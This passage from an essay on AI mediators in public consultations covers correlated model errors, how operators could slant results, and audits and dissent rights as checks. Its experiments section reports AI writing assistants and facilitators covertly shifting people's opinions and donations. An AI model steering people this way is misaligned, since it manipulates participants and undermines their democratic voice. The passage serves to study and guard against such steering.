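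Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring in more information. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one equally good algorithm. But firms did slightly better still when they shared an ensemble, a single system that averaged all the separate estimates, because every decision drew on information from all the algorithms. An ensemble is also harder to game, since a trick that works on one component may have little effect on the average. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, but they show that sharing one system need not mean losing information.

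For public forums, the ensemble would combine drafts from many different mediators and give every town the result. If the aim is one accurate summary of one consultation, the argument for an ensemble is convincing in principle. In practice the gain would be limited, because the simulation assumed independent errors, while Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only two or three independent votes. The similarity between models' errors also weakens the case for giving each town a separate model.

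The reply is much less convincing if forums are supposed to correct each other. Suppose 24 mediators leave out worries about school places and one includes them. If the reports are separate, the one that mentions schools might prompt the minister to ask why the others didn't. An ensemble would probably drop the point before anyone saw it, so all 25 reports would omit it. Ensembles are judged by the accuracy of their combined answer, but correction often depends on people being able to see and investigate a single dissenting answer.

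Forums also discover things as they go. Hedden and Raghavan consider a failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options, and each person picks the one that has done better so far. If everyone shares records, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option at once. Groups with separate records are more likely to keep trying it, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, these groups more often produce the evidence needed to identify it.

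In a hiring simulation, the ensemble avoided this disadvantage because it began with all the separate algorithms' information. Forums cannot do this, because some of the relevant information does not exist until people talk. In Taiwan, taxi drivers' low incomes entered the Uber consultation only at the meeting with officials. The proof also applies when anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, as is the case for forums, which are free to take up any proposal. Hedden and Raghavan write that the proof gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms in such situations, but that a little randomness, or people with varied preferences, may provide enough exploration.

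A shared system makes some faults easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Similarly, one repair to a shared mediator would reach every town, whereas 25 different mediators would each need a separate inspection. This helps with faults that someone has already thought to look for, but separate forums are more useful for revealing faults that no one has anticipated.

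### News agencies and pollsters

Forums in deliberative systems relied on shared sources long before language models. When a news agency makes a mistake, hundreds of newspapers can repeat it. Peter and colleagues point out that the mass media helped set the political agenda by deciding which subjects people heard about. Search engines, social media and other sources later spread that power more widely, but Peter and colleagues warn that a few dominant models could concentrate it again.

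News agencies have safeguards that a shared mediator may lack. Newspapers usually credit the agency, so readers can see when similar stories have one source. Rival agencies and local reporters can often cover the same event and describe it differently. An agency that makes a mistake can send a correction to all its clients. A consultation report could likewise name the model and version used, and organisers could keep the original contributions so they can rerun the analysis if someone finds a fault. Independent accounts are harder to get in caucus mediation, because only the mediator receives what each participant said.

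Separate organisations can make the same mistake, as polling companies did before the British general election of 2015. Most final polls put Labour and the Conservatives about level, but the Conservatives won by more than six points. An inquiry blamed the companies' samples, which had contained too many Labour voters. The companies were competitors and did their own interviews, but their methods of finding respondents had similar weaknesses. Two AI mediators from different companies could also share weaknesses and make the same mistakes.

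The election result exposed the pollsters' mistake within hours. No comparable event tests a group statement or a consultation summary, so an error common to many forums could go undetected for years. Independent comparison is therefore more valuable for AI mediators than for polls.

### Using several models

The obvious remedy, giving forums models from different companies, seems to help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, the lower correlation raises the upper limit on a panel's worth from about 1.9 independent judges to 2.9. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges and did better than any single judge.

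Kohli found a smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In *RoPoLL*, the benefit of adding judges levelled off at about three. A government that uses three well-chosen models therefore probably gets most of the benefit of mixing suppliers.

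The method of combining several models' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent the vote discarded a correct answer that somebody could have found by reading the minority's replies. A consultation would do better to have several models summarise the same responses and an official look at every point that only one model raised.

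Using one model to check another is less promising. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A second model would probably overlook an omission in a summary for the same reason.

Training models for different purposes may create more variety than switching suppliers. In the study by Peter and colleagues, a model built for questions about climate change helped preserve a wider range of solutions. This suggests that forums could benefit from using a specialised model where one exists, although they would still depend on a single model if they all used the same one.

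Changing the method is likely to produce larger differences. Polis maps opinion from votes, without a language model, and a meeting run by a human facilitator relies on neither Polis nor a language model. These methods have other sources of error, such as who turns up or who talks most, so their errors are less likely to coincide with an AI mediator's. If 20 of the 25 towns used the shared mediator and the other five had human facilitators, the minister would learn more from agreement between the two groups than from another 20 reports from the same model. Choosing the five towns at random would also provide the comparison group that the virtual assembly lacked.

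## Who controls the mediator and who can check it

Using models from several companies makes one model's mistakes easier to notice, but someone still chooses the models, writes their instructions and decides what to publish. Participants depend on whoever makes these choices, even if the software works well.

### Seven choices that affect the result

Suppose a city has to cut its library budget and buys an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine to find out what residents think. The city and the company that supplies the mediator are both operators. Between them they make seven choices, any of which could favour closing branches.

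| Choice | How it could favour closures | Who would probably make it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask which branches to close, not whether to close any | City |
| Participants | Invite people by email only, missing those who rely on library computers | City |
| Candidate statements | Produce no draft that keeps every branch open | Company |
| Predicted preferences | Underestimate how strongly some residents object | Company |
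| Aggregation rule | Go by average support, however unhappy the losers are | Company |
| Stopping point | Stop before residents can criticise the first draft | Either |
| Published text | Leave residents' objections out of the report | City |

Even the order of questions can affect the outcome. In *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (2024), the political philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a committee that votes first to hold taxes at their current level, then to spend more on defence, and then to spend more on other things. Each decision may have majority support even though the three are inconsistent. If the committee lets its earlier votes settle the later ones, the result depends on which question came first. A city that asks about taxes before libraries could therefore get a different answer from one that asks about libraries first.

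The company's choices are harder to see. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original Habermas Machine had no mechanism to vary its drafts beyond avoiding exact repeats. If no draft proposes keeping every branch open, the simulated election cannot choose that option, though residents can still ask for it in their critiques. The model that predicts residents' votes may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so the election could get their preferences wrong more often.

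The aggregation rule can change which draft wins even when the drafts stay the same. Suppose the model predicts that five residents would rate draft P at 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1 out of 7, and draft Q at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. P has the higher average, 5.6 to 4.8, but Q would win under a rule that prioritises the least satisfied resident. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Both are defensible, so an operator who wanted P to win could choose the average and give a good reason for it.

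Stopping early would also hurt minorities, who gained extra weight in the Habermas Machine's statements only after the critique round.

### When power amounts to domination

Republican theorists think that domination makes people unfree. Their standard example is a slave whose master never interferes but could at any moment. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit (1996) says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In a consultation, the relevant choice is whether to put a particular view to the decision-makers.

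Applied to AI mediators, the argument has four premises:

1. The operator can alter the result through choices like the seven above.
2. The people affected cannot detect or contest the alteration.
3. They have no comparable way of getting their views to the decision-maker.
4. Anyone who can interfere in other people's choices, without their being able to check it, dominates them.

It follows that the operator dominates the participants, even if it is honest and never alters anything.

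Domination in the republican sense differs from institutional domination, in which one institution controls the other parts of a deliberative system. A small software company could dominate a few hundred residents who have no other way to reach the council, without having any control over the local newspaper, the courts or the council itself. Institutional domination also requires actual control, whereas an unchecked power to interfere is enough for republican domination.

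*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and do not get hungry or proud. An AI mediator does remove the influence of a human chair's moods. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation reduces domination only under certain conditions, including that the algorithm must not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A mediator whose owner can rewrite its instructions at any time does not meet that condition.

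Pettit also counts only more or less intentional acts as interference, so a bias that nobody intended is not interference, however much damage it does. The argument is about the operator's power to introduce a bias, or to find one and leave it in.

Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the fourth premise and defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, the city should ask how likely the operator is to interfere, and a trustworthy company would be much less of a concern. But residents would still need some way to tell whether the company was trustworthy, so they have reason to want checks on either view.

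### Experiments with slanted AI

Several experiments have tested whether a slanted AI system can change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

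Mor Naaman, one of those researchers, and his team later studied more than 2,500 people writing about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw a slanted assistant's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The figure includes people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer did not prevent the shift.

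*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen to people who think for themselves. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. The study's design does not firmly establish cause and effect, but people who rank a mediator's drafts are in a similar position because they can reject any draft they see but cannot choose one the operator's system discarded.

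Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model before making decisions, without knowing whether it was liberal, conservative or neutral. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) found that such conversations moved voters an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, at least as much as professional campaign advertising does. They found no persuasive effect when the same models talked without steering. This strongly supports the first premise, because it means that the effect came from the instructions, which an operator writes in private.

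Operators can also influence results without trying to. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the facilitators shifted donations although nobody had set them up to favour any outcome. Groups with either style of facilitator gave less to the Global Fund for Women. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators turned unusual proposals into reference points by repeating them. The facilitators also wrote a lot. The one that mainly summarised averaged 186 words per round, compared with 128 for its three human participants combined. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so this explanation needs further testing.

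Several popular families of language models also add a slant when they write or improve people's texts on contested topics, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). The paper's simulations suggest that this slant can grow as the texts spread through a social network.

However, a change of opinion does not prove that the AI steered anyone. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected with an AI before a group discussion changed their opinions by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 in the control group. According to the study, they may have thought harder about the question, or the AI may have pushed them. The control group then changed their opinions more during the discussion, so the AI may partly have changed when people reconsidered.

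None of these experiments tested a slanted AI mediator whose drafts a group could criticise and vote on. Participants might catch a slanted draft more easily than a slanted suggestion, because they are looking for faults. Researchers could test this by secretly instructing a mediator to favour one side, then measuring how much of the slant remained after the critique round.

### Three operators

How well the argument works depends on who runs the tool and what else residents can do.

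| | City running its own Polis | Company's closed model in one city | One company for most national consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator alter results? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people detect and contest it? | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Do they have a comparable channel? | Yes | Yes, unless the council closes it | Only if they are well connected |

A city that runs its own copy of Polis controls the seed statements, the invitations and the moderation. Outsiders can check much of this afterwards from the votes, but they cannot tell from the published code whether the city's server runs the same code, or from the votes who never got an invitation. Residents can still go to a councillor or a newspaper, so the city has little more power over them than in an ordinary consultation.

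When the mediator runs on a company's closed model, residents see a statement and perhaps a second draft. City officials may see no more, so the city also depends on the company's good behaviour. The city can cancel the contract, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem. As long as councillors hold public meetings and answer letters, the company controls only one route to them, and the third premise is false. If the council abolished its library hearings because it now had a mediator, the premise would be much closer to true.

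A company that handled most national consultations would have more power, but not over everyone. If its system dropped an objection to a new housing law, a landlords' association could still phone the minister's office. A tenant who belonged to no organisation could write to a member of parliament, but one letter carries less weight than a report on 50,000 responses. The company would therefore dominate the tenant more than the association. If departments lost other ways of learning what the public thought, the company might achieve institutional domination as well.

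A government might also supply the tool itself, as Britain's did with Consult. Parliament can question ministers about a government tool more easily than it can question a private company. But the government would then ask the questions, run the software that analyses the answers, and make the decision.

Under Pettit's "tough-luck test" for public decisions, people who lose should have good reason to think that they were unlucky and that the decision was not the work of a hostile will. Suppose a woman's branch library closes after a Polis consultation. She could look at the votes and see that most people disagreed with her. If the closure had followed a closed mediation instead, she would have only a fluent statement and could not tell whether she had lost fairly, so the closed system would fail the test even if its result was fair.

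### What companies and organisers gain

Oleart and Palomo Hernández think enthusiasm for these tools distracts people from who owns them. They use "technosolutionism" to mean treating a political problem as a technical one that technology can fix. In their account, designers see that citizens' assemblies are small and slow, offer AI as the remedy, and ignore who sets the agenda and which groups are missing from public debate.

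In 2023, researchers observed a European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds. Organisers gave participants goggles and avatars for a meeting in a virtual version of the European Commission, but almost all of the session took place on an ordinary video call. The panel's recommendations were very friendly to business. In these panels, the organisers' team also pooled the groups' proposals and put together the final set for participants to vote on. This gave the team much the same power as a mediator that controls the candidate statements.

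Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that everyone who supplies such events has something to gain. Consultancies can run assemblies with less work, technology companies can look as if they listen to the public, and institutions can present their policies as the people's choice. They also point to close ties between researchers and companies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours using AI for mass deliberation, advised an OpenAI programme in 2023. She has also said that the companies' incentives are "completely misaligned with the common good".

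These ties are a reason for scrutiny, but they do not show that any company changed a result. The virtual worlds panel might have favoured business because of the experts it heard or because its members already held those views. The account of how organisers assembled the final proposals is better evidence, although it mostly concerns the power of people rather than software. The article's alternative is to connect deliberation to parties, trade unions and social movements. This would give people the other channels that the unorganised tenant in the domination argument lacks.

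Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, shares some of this scepticism. Reformers have expected new technology to rescue democracy since the optical telegraph in revolutionary France, and in 1919 a San Francisco newspaper claimed that the telephone would revive the spirit of ancient Athens. Peixoto thinks people with such hopes neglect the power structures that determine whether participation has any effect. But he also suggests that AI could make it easier for citizens to organise and harder for institutions to ignore them, which would give the tenant some of the association's advantages.

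Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the fullest recent case for the tools in *Position*. They argue that good deliberation currently reaches only a few people because it needs trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants. AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, all at a small extra cost per person. They say it should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and help citizens without replacing them. They cite an experiment in which a language model suggested more considerate wording during political arguments. The suggestions improved the conversations without shifting people's views on policy, so an assistant can evidently help people talk without steering their opinions.

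Enríquez and colleagues accept that AI concentrates power in those who control it. Their main answer is open-source software, such as Polis, the participation platform Decidim, and Deliberation.io, which lets communities adapt and audit its AI components. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the statements itself, which risks replacing deliberation. By this standard, Polis is fairly safe and the Habermas Machine is more doubtful.

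The distinction is useful because a participant can look up who wrote a Polis statement and how people voted, but cannot trace a generated compromise as easily. The operator still has power, though, because moderators choose the statements among which Polis can find agreement. Enríquez and colleagues also say that open-source release ensures that the software remains a public good. That claim is too strong, because a community with the code still needs people who can read it, a server to run it on, and officials willing to let the community make changes.

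Proponents of AI mediators reply to sceptics that public debate already takes place on platforms designed to hold people's attention. This is a good argument for replacing a hostile comment thread with an AI mediator, but a weaker one for replacing a library hearing, where residents can already question the people in charge.

### Human chairs and civil servants

People who run meetings and consultations have always had similar powers. A chair decides who speaks and when to stop, and a civil servant decides which objections go into the minister's summary. If they do not dominate the public, it may seem unfair to say that the operator of an AI mediator does.

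One change to a shared AI mediator's instructions could affect hundreds of meetings the same afternoon, all in the same direction, whereas a biased human chair affects one meeting and the next will probably have a chair with other biases. A senior civil servant can influence more meetings than a chair, but has to work through colleagues who may object or talk to a journalist.

People can also see a chair cut someone off, whereas in caucus mediation nobody can see how the mediator treats anyone else. This seems to bother people even when little is at stake. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), some participants received private messages from the facilitator and others received messages that the whole group could read. Those with group messages rated the facilitator higher on nearly every question, while some with private messages disliked that their teammates got different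 responses. A mediator's conduct is therefore harder to see than a chair's, but not necessarily harder to see than that of civil servants, who usually summarise consultations out of public sight.

At present, human officials are easier to hold to account than AI mediators. A committee can call an official to explain a summary, and the official may face discipline for falsifying it. A company that runs an AI mediator answers mainly to the city that signed the contract, and may treat its prompts as trade secrets. But software can keep a complete record of its inputs, drafts and predicted votes, and an auditor can run it again with one thing changed, which is impossible with an official. If the law required operators to keep such records and show them to auditors, an AI mediator could be easier to hold to account than the official it replaced.

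The comparison also assumes that an AI mediator replaces a human one. Parisi and colleagues point out that professional facilitators rarely attend five-minute meetings, so the usual alternative to AI there is no facilitator. In such meetings, AI adds a power that nobody held before.

### Opening and auditing the system

Publishing a mediator's code, prompts and weights (the numbers learned in training) would let outsiders repeat its work. Public code allowed Gelauff to trace the bug in how Polis chose statements, but the bug lasted more than a year, which suggests that outsiders find errors slowly unless someone is paid to look. Language models are harder to inspect because nobody can find a slant by reading billions of weights. Outsiders would have to test the model, ideally on the participants' own opinions, which may be confidential. Enríquez and colleagues add that a system could be fully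 transparent about how it works and still manipulate people.

Auditors can detect a slant without explaining the model's inner workings. Parisi and colleagues discovered the steering by comparing decisions made with and without a facilitator for each charity separately, and a satisfaction survey would have missed it. Researchers can examine commercial systems too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts.

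To test the library mediator, an auditor could submit four opinions for closures and one against, then reverse the sides and check whether the lone dissenter got equal treatment. The auditor would have to repeat the test after every update, because a clean result for one version does not show that the next is fair. Few cities could do this alone, given the lack of capacity that Weinberg describes, so it would make sense for a national body to test products for all of them. Pettit suggests that such reviews of public bodies could be routine or follow a complaint. Mediators need routine reviews as well as complaint-driven ones, because residents cannot complain about a slant they have not noticed.

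### Giving participants a check of their own

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted votes and letting them correct the predictions during the deliberation. Participants could also be asked a question when a prediction is uncertain. If the machine wrongly predicted that Ben would accept a branch closure, he could correct this before the simulated election. The proposal is untested, and it is discouraging that few people corrected their agents in HABERMOLT. Correcting a short ranking takes less effort than correcting an agent, but some people might exaggerate their preferences to gain influence. Correcting predictions would also not add options that the mediator never drafted.

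Tessler and colleagues also suggest building a large group's statement in stages, which they call hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, combine these in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the ten cluster statements into one. This would produce 111 statements, but checking any one of them would mean reading only ten texts instead of a thousand. If an objection disappeared, residents could find the stage where it was lost.

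However, the stages also let the operator choose who sits where. If six of the ten places are enough to win at each stage, a view could prevail with only 216 supporters out of 1,000, provided that six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. If they were spread evenly, they would have about two seats per table and lose everywhere. A mediator that gave minorities proportional weight would reduce this effect, but the city should still assign seats by public lottery. Tessler and colleagues say that the method needs testing in real settings, and that people can check it only if the operator publishes the statements from every stage.

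Participants should also be able to reshape how a system represents them, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. One simple way would be to give them the right to publish a dissent alongside the group statement, as judges do when they disagree with a court's majority. If the library statement said that residents accepted two closures, those who did not could explain why in their own words, and the city would have to print their explanation without letting the mediator edit it. This would weaken the second and third premises, because dissenters could contest the text and reach councillors directly.

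The right to dissent is untested in AI mediation, and a determined minority could use it to make a broad agreement look weak. Printing the number of people who signed a dissent would help readers judge how widely it is shared. Participants in caucus mediation would also need a way to contact each other. Otherwise, 40 people with the same objection might each believe they were alone.
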